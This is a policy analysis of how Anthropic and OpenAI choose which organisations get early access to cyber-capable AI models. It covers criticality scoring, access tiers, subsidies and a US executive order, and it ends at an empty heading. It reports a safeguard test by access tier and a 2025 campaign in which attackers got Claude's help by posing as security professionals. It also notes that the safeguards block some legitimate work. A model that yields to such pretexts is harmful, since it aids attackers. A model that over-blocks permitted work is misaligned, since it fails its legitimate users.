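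A patch helps only if it reaches running systems. The maker of a browser that updates itself can see how quickly users move to a new version. The maintainer of a library usually can't, because other companies have built copies into their products and each has to release its own update. Some equipment rarely gets updates. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, note that installing every patch would disrupt hospitals and utilities, which have to keep their systems running all day, and that it is often unnecessary. Figures on installed patches therefore understate the safety of an operator that has blocked the attack in some other way.

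### The developers' criteria

In April, Anthropic admitted over 40 organisations besides its launch partners, describing them as ones that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure", which sets no threshold. In June, it added about 150 more and was more specific. It wrote that a successful attack on the code of any of these partners could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group covered industries that had few members in the first, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

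Anthropic did not publish how it made the estimate. It did not explain whether it counted only a partner's customers or also everyone who depends on those customers, or what an attack must do to "affect" somebody. It gave no duration or probability. It also did not explain why it included the partners that fell below 100 million.

Duration alone can reverse the ranking of two failures. If 100 million people lose a service for an hour, they lose about four million person-days of it. If a city of half a million has no water for ten days, its residents lose five million person-days, even though the first failure affects 200 times as many people. A day without water is also far worse than a day without most online services.

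The criterion also favours suppliers over operators. Hardly any hospital or water utility serves 100 million people, but a company that makes equipment for thousands of them might. Many of the new partners were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. The criterion is a sensible way to find widely shared software, but it doesn't show where an hour of repair work would do the most good, which also depends on how likely an attack is and whether users would install the fix.

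OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to organisations that provide essential services without much money for security. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, which it wanted recipients to use within six months. The programme starts in the United States and puts these groups first:

- water and wastewater systems
- operators of the electric grid
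- state and local governments
- community and regional banks
- nonprofits
- open-source maintainers
- other organisations with limited security resources

OpenAI reasons that these groups have the widest gap between their responsibilities and their resources, and that many of their teams look after complex, ageing systems. It set no minimum number of users and didn't rank the groups, although a water system's failure has very different consequences from a small bank's. Apart from the open-source maintainers, most of these organisations run software that somebody else wrote. They can search it for flaws and change its settings, but they may have to wait for the supplier to fix it.

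### Official lists of what is critical

The US government was making lists of what to protect long before AI models could search code. Its database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants and dams. San Francisco had listed its whole light-rail system as one asset, while New York had listed its subway stations separately. Auditors found no assurance that the database included the truly critical assets.

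Congress ordered a stricter list in 2007, and by May 2021 it had 1,404 entries, 88 in the top category. The list was still of little use for cybersecurity. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 12 officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that ran the programme, and ten infrastructure stakeholders. Nine of the officials and all ten stakeholders questioned how relevant or useful the list was. The stakeholders counted cyberattacks among their most common threats, but the list did not reflect cyberattacks. Since 2017, no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories had sent updates to the list in any one year.

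CISA had meanwhile tried starting from services. In 2019 it published a set of 55 national critical functions, which *National Critical Functions* defines as functions of government and business so vital that disrupting them would debilitate security, the economy, or public health and safety. The functions fall into four areas: connecting, distributing, managing and supplying. The *National Critical Functions Set* includes operating the core communications network, providing internet routing and distributing electricity.

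Starting from functions such as "distribute electricity" can reveal that several organisations rely on the same supplier, which a list of individual sites might miss. But a function can't be scanned like a program, so someone still has to find out which software each function needs and what would happen without that software. Much of that information belongs to private operators.

NIST instead classified software by what it can do. President Biden's Executive Order 14028, of May 2021, told the standards agency to define critical software for federal purchasing and security rules. Under NIST's definition, software is critical if it, or a component on which it directly depends, has at least one of five attributes:

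1. It runs with elevated privileges or manages privileges.
2. It has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources.
3. It controls access to data or to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.
4. It performs a function critical to trust, such as a security function.
5. It operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

NIST's definition of critical software covers operating systems, browsers, password and identity systems, firewalls and backup software. It can be applied without download figures, and it includes even an obscure backup tool that could expose an entire company. But it doesn't rank critical programs or distinguish between those used by a hospital and those used by a hobby club. NIST recommended starting with security-critical software that organisations run on their own premises, and left components of operational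 technology for a possible later phase.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want federal agencies to use NIST's definition to set priorities for software the government builds for itself. Glasswing's partners mostly work on commercial and open-source code, and nobody outside the government can repair government-built software. A ranking by public use would also miss this software, even if a military or tax system depended heavily on it.

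### Scoring open-source projects

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group known as OpenSSF, publishes a formula that gives each open-source project a score from 0 to 1. The programmer Rob Pike designed it. Each input *S*ᵢ has a weight *α*ᵢ and a threshold *T*ᵢ, above which a larger value earns nothing extra:

*C* = (1 / Σ*α*ᵢ) × Σ [*α*ᵢ × log(1 + *S*ᵢ) / log(1 + max(*S*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ))]

The logarithm keeps huge projects from dominating. Going from 9 to 99 mentions raises the score as much as going from 99 to 999. The default inputs in OpenSSF's *Criticality Score* are these, where a commit is a recorded change to the code and an issue is a bug report or request:

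| Input | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Months since the project began | 1 | 120 |
| Months since the last update | −1 | 120 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 |
| Organisations they belong to | 1 | 10 |
| Commits per week, last year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Releases, last year | 0.5 | 26 |
| Issues closed, last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Issues updated, last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Comments per issue, last 90 days | 1 | 15 |
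| Mentions in other projects' commit messages | 2 | 500,000 |

The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index*, which uses the score to select projects from outside the foundation, includes a worked example that divides by the wrong number. For a project with 4,000 contributors and 39,830 mentions, the ten weighted terms add up to 7.998. The example divides this by 9.5 to get 0.841, but the weights add up to 8.5, so the score should be 0.941. OpenSSF's own result for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers, also fits a divisor of 8.5.

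A larger problem is that most of the inputs measure activity. For example, a hypothetical finished C library might be 25 years old, with three contributors from one organisation, no updates for two years and 1,000 commit messages that mention it. With no recent commits, releases or issues, it would score about 0.23. If 500,000 messages mentioned it, the most the formula counts, it would score only 0.35. Any busy project with many contributors would rank above it, even if hardly anything depended on that project.

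Counting mentions is a rough substitute for counting dependents, the projects that rely on a piece of software. OpenSSF chose it because it works for C, which has no central record of dependencies. Pfeiffer objects that a project with a common name, such as "tasks", collects false matches. OpenSSF's published lists also cover only projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. PostgreSQL, SQLite, FFmpeg and other old, widely used projects are developed mainly elsewhere. GitHub may hold a copy of such a project, but its figures for contributors and discussions then describe only the copy.

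Pfeiffer proposed two other measures. PageRank, which Google developed for web pages, ranks a package highly if other highly ranked packages depend on it. The truck factor is the number of developers a project could lose before it was in danger. Pfeiffer estimated it by assigning each file to the person who wrote the most lines in it, then counting how many people it took to cover half the files. Among the 92 projects he could compare, the OpenSSF score had almost no correlation with PageRank (0.03) and a moderate correlation with the truck factor (0.54). Projects with more core developers therefore tended to score higher, although projects that rely on one person may need more help.

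His own measures have weaknesses too. Several of the highest-ranked packages, including JUnit, Mocha and PHPUnit, are code-testing tools that programmers seldom ship to users, so an ordinary flaw in one exposes fewer people than its rank suggests. The truck factor for Requests, a popular Python library, was one because its founder wrote most of the original code, although a group now maintains it. A small team is evidence of neglect or vulnerability to a takeover, which isn't the same as evidence of flaws that an AI model could find.

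The Linux Foundation's census of open-source software began in 2015, after Heartbleed. It ranked packages from Debian, a version of Linux, and gave the compression tool xz-utils 6 points out of 13, which put it in row 254. In 2024 a programmer discovered that somebody had planted a back door in xz-utils after gaining its maintainer's trust. *The mismeasure of open source* argues that the census was better than its reputation, and that its more serious fault was leaving packages out. The census scored only packages above a certain number of reported installations, which excluded sudo and polkit, which control administrator rights on many Linux machines.

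The Linux Foundation worked with researchers at Harvard on the later editions, in 2022 and 2024, and used better data. Companies that scan their customers' software reported which open-source packages they had found in working applications. The 2024 edition drew on more than 12 million observations from over 10,000 companies. These data reflect actual use much more closely than downloads or GitHub stars do. The researchers ranked npm packages separately because JavaScript programmers split their code into unusually small pieces. But the data cover libraries inside applications at organisations that pay for scanning, so the census gives little information about operating systems and even less about the controllers in a water plant.

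### An illustrative calculation

A defender can combine the criteria by asking how much expected harm an hour of expert work would prevent:

priority = *p* × *H* × *r* / *c*

Here *p* is the chance of an attack that the repair would stop, *H* is the harm that attack would do, *r* is the chance that the fix is installed in time, and *c* is the number of expert hours. *H* accounts for users, dependents, severity and recovery time. The figures below are invented for illustration, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

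| Software | *p* | *H* | *r* | *c* | Harm prevented | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared library | 0.2 | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Browser | 0.3 | 100 | 0.9 | 600 | 27 | 0.045 |
| Water-plant controller | 0.1 | 300 | 0.05 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.015 |

The controller comes last because only one fix in twenty would arrive in time, even though an attack on it would do three times as much harm and repairing it takes the fewest hours. If plants installed half of the fixes, its priority would rise to 0.15 and it would come first by a wide margin. It would overtake the library once *r* exceeded about 0.17. The defender would have to raise the harm estimate, *H*, from 300 to more than 1,000 to get the same result.

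The ranking of the library above the browser is much less certain. If the browser took 500 hours instead of 600, it would score 0.054 and rank above the library. If the chance of an attack on the library were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the library would score 0.0375 and rank below the browser. Nobody can estimate the chance of a future attack that precisely, so a defender with these figures should treat the two as tied.

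The formula also assumes that half the work brings half the benefit. Suppose instead that each job is useful only when complete, and that the defender has 600 hours. Working down the list, the defender would repair the library, have too little time left for the browser, and go on to the controller. This would prevent 11.5 units of harm, whereas spending all 600 hours on the browser would prevent 27.

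The formula leaves out the fact that attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Let *p*′ be the chance of an attack on unpatched systems after publication. The expected harm is then (1 − *r*) × *p*′ × *H*, compared with *p* × *H* before, so publishing increases expected harm if *p*′ is greater than *p* / (1 − *r*). For the library, the chance of attack would have to double, from 20 to 40 per cent. For the controller, it would only have to rise from 10 to about 10.5 per cent. Where hardly anyone installs patches, publishing a fix can be worse than leaving the flaw alone, unless the operators have some other protection by then.

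### Shared software or essential services

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt accept that programmes like Glasswing benefit defenders broadly, because one repair to widely shared software protects many organisations. These programmes also send their findings to teams that can act on them. A browser company can test a patch and deliver it to its users, while a hospital with a flawed scanner may only be able to report the problem and wait for a fix.

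Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported in May, citing four unnamed sources, that suppliers of operational technology and their industry groups were pressing for access to Mythos. They argued that Anthropic's first group, mainly large technology and financial companies, had left out a part of critical infrastructure that is widely exposed and often attacked. The suppliers have a commercial interest in access, but Anthropic acknowledged in June that power and water had not been well represented.

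If defenders rank all software by how widely it is used, specialised software such as a pump's control program will always come last, even as attacks on it become easier.

Ee and Kraprayoon propose considering both sectors and the dependencies that cut across them. For sectors, they would start with energy, water, transport and communications instead of everything that officially counts as critical infrastructure, which includes shopping malls. They recommend CISA's list of critical functions as a starting point and would consider recovery time as well as the loss of service. For the military, they put the command and communication systems for nuclear weapons first, and they add civilian ports that the armed forces need to move troops and supplies.

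Shared dependencies include open-source packages and commercial security products. One example is LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI agent systems use. Attackers slipped code into it that stole users' credentials. The attack shows how many systems one package can affect, though searching for accidental flaws would not necessarily have prevented it. If defenders have time left, Ee and Kraprayoon would turn to hardware, where flaws are rare but the affected machines may stay in service for decades.

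They don't say how to weigh a sector against a shared dependency when both need the same experts, but often the two need different experts. Repairing a library takes people who know its code, and they do the work once. Protecting old equipment may mean disconnecting it from the internet or restricting who can send it commands, and an engineer has to do this at every site. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt recommend AI systems that suggest such measures where patching isn't feasible.

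In the illustrative calculation, suppose that engineers could protect the water controllers in half of the cases, raising *r* to 0.5, but had to spend 20 hours at each of 50 plants. The work would take 1,000 hours instead of 100, and the priority would be 0.015, the same as it was for the patch. The controllers would still come last on a single list. But most of the engineers who could do this work couldn't repair a browser, so delaying it wouldn't save the browser team any time. With a separate list for each kind of expert, both groups could start at once and would compete only for money and for the few people who can do both jobs.

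OpenAI's support for water systems is an early example of help on site. After attacks on American utilities, it offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in usage credits, access to Daybreak and technical assistance. By its account, teams checked code and settings, developed patches and confirmed that they worked while the water kept running. The account shows that such work is possible, but OpenAI did not say how many systems the teams protected, so the cost per plant can't be worked out from it.

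Equipment makers belong on both lists. A company that supplies controllers to hundreds of plants is a shared dependency within an essential sector, and its programmers can fix a flaw once for all of those plants. New controllers would ship without the flaw. Before publishing the fix, the company could send operators of installed controllers instructions for blocking the attack.

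## Choosing who gets early access

The people who can find a flaw often can't repair it. To protect a hospital's scanner, for example, an AI developer could give early access to the scanner's manufacturer, the hospital, a security firm the hospital hires, the volunteers who maintain a software library the scanner uses, or an independent researcher who studies medical devices. It could also search for flaws itself and report the results.

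Each extra recipient increases the chance that an attacker will gain access to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation with access has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of misusing the model or losing it to an intruder, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. With 200 it is 63 per cent, and with 2,000 it is almost certain. The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns* (2026) appeared 17 days after the launch of Project Glasswing, when about fifty organisations had access. A developer that wants to admit thousands therefore has to limit what most of them can do with the model.

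### What each candidate can fix

A software maker can find a flaw, fix it and ship the fix without telling any outsider. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an earlier Anthropic model. A maker already has its own code, so letting it search that code adds little risk. But a maker may be slow to fix an embarrassing flaw that nobody else knows about.

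A large operator, such as a bank or a cloud company, can repair the software it wrote itself. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. An operator that finds a flaw in software it bought has to wait for the supplier to repair it, and in the meantime knows about a flaw that affects the supplier's other customers. Many companies are both makers and operators. For example, signageOS runs more than 180,000 connected devices, mostly public screens, on over 50 kinds of hardware. invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that signageOS uses Mythos on its own software and plans to tell hardware manufacturers privately about any flaws in theirs.

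Security firms usually can't change a client's code, but they can test whether an attack would work. They can also update their own products to detect or block the attack before a patch exists, which helps thousands of clients at once. To do this well they need the functions that are most dangerous in the wrong hands, especially exploit writing. They also have a commercial reason to want access before their competitors.

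Open-source maintainers can fix a shared library for everyone who uses it, if they have the time. Vetting them is difficult because many work alone, without an employer to vouch for them or a security department to protect their accounts. The attacker who planted the backdoor in xz-utils had first become a trusted maintainer, and would have qualified for early access if the only requirement were a record of useful contributions.

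Independent researchers look at products that nobody else is checking, and a manufacturer can't simply order them to keep quiet. But they can't repair the flaws they find, and an AI developer has little evidence of what they will do with the information. A researcher could report a sample exploit to the manufacturer for a reward or sell it to a criminal.

If the AI developer searches for flaws itself, nobody else needs access to the model. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, regular scans. This approach avoids most of the risk of misuse by outsiders, but it leaves one company knowing about a growing number of unrepaired flaws in other people's software, and the maintainers still have to fix them.

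The company that searches for flaws also decides how long software makers have before it publishes them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic will cut this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws it reports from January 2027. Anthropic acknowledged that this could put more pressure on maintainers. It exempted scanner findings that no human has reviewed, and it will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

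For a browser that updates itself, giving its maker early access to the model may be enough. But a neglected library may have no maintainer with time to use the model. In that case, the AI developer would do better to search for vulnerabilities itself and pay someone to fix them.

### The partners Anthropic chose

Anthropic named eleven launch partners for Glasswing in April:

- Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud services and write much other software
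- Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, which make devices, chips or network equipment and the software for them
- CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products
- JPMorganChase, a bank
- the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects

Most organizations on the list could repair a lot of widely used code themselves. Only JPMorganChase was mainly an operator, and the list included no hospital, utility or independent researcher.

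Anthropic did not name the more than 40 other organisations it admitted at the same time. Some identified themselves, and Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* lists the Pentagon among the participants. Anthropic also did not name the roughly 150 organisations it added in June. Sources told CyberScoop that the new group included Netskope, a cloud-security company, and Rubrik, which manages and backs up data. Rubrik confirmed this, according to IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ*. Anthropic told reporters that it would not disclose the organisations or their countries, and the choice of countries became a separate dispute.

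Keeping the list of partners secret may protect them, since publishing it would show attackers where to look for the model. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the selection. A hospital can't find out whether the company that makes its scanners has access, and a supplier that was left out can't compare itself with those that were chosen.

Some people outside the company supported the restricted release. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described it as in many respects the sort of responsible disclosure security researchers had long wanted. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Glasswing "really necessary" because he expected that within about six months open-weight models would match the best models at finding bugs.

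Even after the June expansion, the programme had admitted only about 200 organisations. Anthropic wrote at the time that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

### Applying for a tier

Security teams that apply to Anthropic's combined programme choose one of three tiers. OpenAI's Daybreak has two, Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, and OpenAI in its own guide set out the rules, which look like this side by side:

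| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main security controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | A second proof of identity at sign-in; new access keys every seven days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Also authorised attack simulations and exploit writing | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also phishing-resistant sign-in, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks |
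| Anthropic Specialized Access | Also attack tests on systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws and patches | Organisations and individuals | For individuals, a physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Also authorised attack simulations and exploit writing | Organisations | Single sign-on; extra network restrictions for the strongest model |

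Both companies check who is applying. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical, government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. It asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI requires individuals to be adults, have a paid account and verify their identity. For businesses, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a check by an outside company, Persona, followed by OpenAI's review of whether the applicant is suitable.

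These checks are better at establishing who somebody is than what they intend, so for Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of previous security work. A company's internal team must show that the company runs a real security programme, name the team's leader, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A professional testing firm can offer any one of several proofs, such as an accreditation or a single recent credit for discovering a CVE. Small firms without such a proof need, among other things, at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

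A patient criminal group could probably meet some of these requirements, though meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic also relies on organisations' own attestations for several of the security controls, but it can enforce others itself. For example, its software won't activate a team's access until the team's access keys meet the time limit.

Anthropic offers its strongest models in every approval tier and changes only how much the safeguards block, while OpenAI also varies the model. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but its users get Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models only with the standard safeguards. Approval for Red gives users looser safeguards on those models and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, while GPT-6 Cyber requires yet another approval. A volunteer maintainer can therefore use Anthropic's best model for approved defensive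 work, but would have to choose between OpenAI's newest models and looser safeguards.

Keeping records of what users do makes misuse easier to detect, and Anthropic requires it of most participants. It exempts organisations that already had permission to use Fable or Mythos without data retention, and it plans to let eligible companies keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI handles requests for no data retention separately from Daybreak approval. But the records may describe unrepaired flaws in a participant's software, so whoever stores them has to protect them as carefully as the model.

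According to Help Net Security, the old Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, without needing new approval for the models they already used. Anthropic says this tier is for teams that test systems such as flight software, and it reviews new applicants with the US government. But many launch partners mainly write software, and according to the guide, most infrastructure operators working on defence don't need this level of access. The members' place in the new programme therefore reflects Anthropic's choices in April and June more than its current criteria.

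### Anthropic's test of the tiers

Anthropic also ran its attack challenges for Claude Opus 5.5, a set called CyScenarioBench, with the safeguards for Defense Access. There were 50 trials at each level of access, five per challenge:

| Access | Trials that the safeguards blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
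| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time with no safeguards, almost the same as the 68 per cent under Red Team Access. 67.6 per cent of 50 is not a whole number, so this figure must come from a different number of runs or a different scoring method.

With Defense Access, the safeguards prevented about 88 per cent of the successes the model had with Red Team Access. The model still succeeded in four of the 50 trials, completing the attack every time it was not blocked. If the trials were independent, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 3 to 19 per cent. Five attempts at the same challenge are not really independent, so the uncertainty is greater. Somebody with a stolen Defense account could also keep trying after the fifth attempt.

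With Red Team Access, the safeguards made no measurable difference on these tasks. They still block some actions, such as deploying ransomware. But for attacks like those in the test, safety depends on admitting the right people and noticing if one of them misbehaves.

The benchmark doesn't measure how well Anthropic does either of these things. In the campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming to be security professionals. Under the tiers, applicants make that claim on a form instead of in the conversation, and the company can ask for documents. To find out whether this works, testers would have to submit false applications and count how many succeed, or take over an approved account and see how long the company takes to notice.

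The test also contained only attacks, so it doesn't measure how often the safeguards block legitimate work. Anthropic warns approved users in every tier to expect some blocks on tasks that their tier allows. OpenAI has also acknowledged that limiting Astra would prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate repair work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

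### Heartbleed, Spectre and Meltdown

Long before Glasswing, some companies learned of serious flaws ahead of others, and those who had to wait complained.

A Google researcher discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, in March 2014. Google repaired its own servers and told OpenSSL's maintainers on 1 April. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook also had protection in place before the public announcement on 7 April. Amazon, Yahoo and most suppliers of Linux systems got no comparable warning and had to start their repairs after attackers could read about the flaw. The maintainers had planned to wait two more days, but they announced it early because a Finnish company had found the flaw independently, which convinced them that the secret was no longer safe. Within days of the announcement, somebody used Heartbleed to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

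Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in the design of most modern processors that could let one program read another's data. Google told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about them in June 2017, and the largest cloud and operating-system companies then spent months preparing fixes. The companies planned to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018, but Linux programmers had to do part of the work in public, outsiders guessed what it was for, and the companies went public six days early. Many smaller cloud companies and the US government's computer emergency team first heard of the flaws then. Despite the long preparation, Intel's first update made some machines restart unexpectedly, so later in January Intel told customers to stop installing it.

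In both cases, early notice seems to have depended more on existing business and technical relationships than on any estimate of where an attack would do the most harm. The secret also came out sooner than planned, which hurt those who hadn't been told the most because they had not prepared.

Glasswing shares the first problem, since Anthropic invited many companies it already worked with. The second differs because a leaked flaw reveals one mistake, which a patch can remove, while a leaked model would let attackers look for new flaws indefinitely. However, a partner with early access to a model can still announce each flaw and its fix to everyone at the same time. If Google had found Heartbleed with a restricted model, it would still have had to decide whether to tell Amazon.

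### Large companies and everyone else

Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* explains that Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings confidential. Critics objected that this could leave smaller organisations exposed. In Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026), Jacob Warner, IT director at Xcape, complained of "hoarding those findings among an elite tier of tech firms". Anthropic replied that the partners had asked for confidentiality, and in May it let them share findings with other security teams and the public, under the usual rules of responsible disclosure.

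Some confidentiality was sensible. If a partner had told a thousand security teams about an unrepaired flaw in a common library, one of them might well have leaked it. But that risk doesn't justify keeping quiet about search methods, or about flaws that already had a fix. The new rule also allows partners to share but doesn't require them to. TNW's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* points out that members still see Mythos's findings first, and that outsiders depend on what members pass on.

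Membership can also have commercial value. In the press release *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026), Interact Software, which sells internal websites to companies, presents its Defense Access as a benefit to customers. A competitor still waiting for a decision on its application can't make the same claim, even if its software is safer. Wider access reduces this advantage. By November the programme included a company that manages advertising screens, which would have been hard to imagine in April. invidis notes that such systems are not trivial targets, because a breach at another supplier had put a false bomb warning on bus-stop displays in Los Angeles.

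Independent researchers had a different complaint. Tech Jacks Solutions, a minor trade site, argued that Glasswing largely excluded specialists in attacking software, even though they were the best qualified to judge whether Mythos was dangerous enough to restrict. Since October, bug-bounty hunters, who report flaws for rewards, have been able to apply for Defense Access as individuals. They still can't apply for Red Team Access, and OpenAI's standard route to Daybreak Red is also open only to organisations.

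This matters because a manufacturer may ignore a report that lacks a working exploit, or pay less for it. Both companies reserve exploit writing for the tiers that individuals can't apply for. Their caution is understandable, since freelancers have no employer to supervise them. But a researcher with a ten-year public record may be safer to admit than a testing firm registered last year. The companies could admit a few such researchers for a limited period and monitor their use closely. OpenAI already makes exceptions for a few individuals to use Red, though nobody can apply for one.

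Applicants who fail have few ways to challenge the decision. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and they keep any lower tier they qualify for. But Anthropic also judges the second application, and it can withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. OpenAI warns that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, but Red Team decisions were taking longer because of high demand. A delay can harm an applicant nearly as much as a refusal if attackers are about to get a similar model.

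Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the June expansion was a good step but asked, in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, whether AI companies should set the terms of such partnerships and choose whom to invite. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be best suited to run the work. Such a body could hear appeals and would have less reason to favour a developer's customers, though it would need technical staff and information that only the developers now have.

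### Subsidies and the shortage of staff

The developers have answered the charge that they favour large companies mainly with money. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost almost $20,000, a small expense for Microsoft but more than most volunteer projects could afford without help.

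Credits pay for searching, but most projects don't have enough people to deal with the results. In April Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security: $2.5 million to OpenSSF and a related project, Alpha-Omega, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, the donation would pay for 20 engineers for one year, to serve thousands of projects. The nominal value of the credits was up to 25 times the cash donation. In August Anthropic announced a further $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

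OpenAI's commitment of $1 billion is much larger, but a good part of it is access to OpenAI's own products, whose price it sets. Recipients also have to use the access while the offer lasts. OpenAI had six months in mind, and a town with one overworked IT manager may not use even a small share of it in that time. Ji told IT Brew that it was still unclear how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit, because infrastructure providers in particular have great difficulty installing fixes.

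OpenAI conceded that access is useful only to defenders with training and support. It therefore began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps American public bodies defend their networks. The pilot is meant to train a first group of government and water-system staff and help them check and prioritise the model's findings. Anthropic acknowledged in October that Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced the risk enough. Its new programme for critical infrastructure sends engineers to work on site with the people who run the equipment.

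Small organisations can also benefit from a model without having access to it. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that in August OpenAI extended Daybreak to firms such as Accenture, IBM and Sophos so that they could use its models to protect their customers. By September its partners had announced more than 35 products and services of this kind. Anthropic approves each such service separately. In a managed service, the firm's own staff must run the model and review the results, and the customer never gives the model instructions.

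A water utility without a security team would probably benefit more from hiring such a firm than from having its own account. Using a firm also means fewer people handle the model. But the utility will have to pay the firm once any subsidy ends, and it still needs somebody who knows the plant well enough to decide when it is safe to install a fix.

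## What governments decide, and the dispute over excluded countries

Anthropic itself chose the partners for Project Glasswing in April 2026. The US government has since taken part in such choices, which affects other countries because the leading models come from American companies. Foreign governments can ask for access or pay for alternatives, but they can't order an American developer to include their banks and hospitals.

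### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. That draft gave the government 90 days with a new model before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an even earlier version would have made the review compulsory. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days, and participation is voluntary.

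The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary process with four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. The agencies test the model's cyber capabilities with a classified process and compare them with a threshold.
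3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

A covered frontier model is therefore any model the NSA director designates. Keeping the test secret avoids showing foreign states which abilities American officials fear most, but it also keeps outsiders from checking that the NSA treats competing companies alike. In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), Sacks wrote that the process was meant for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not for incremental versions, but the order contains no such limit.

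The government's 30 calendar days come before the trusted partners receive the model. The order sets no length for the partners' access, which is when most repairs would happen, so a developer could follow it while giving the government a month and its partners a week. Sacks argued that companies could run the 30 days alongside their other preparations without delaying anything. But if a developer waits for the government to finish before giving anyone else access, defenders at companies start up to a month later.

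The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or pre-clearance for new models. This statement limits only how officials may read that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls, and the order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

### What the agencies delivered

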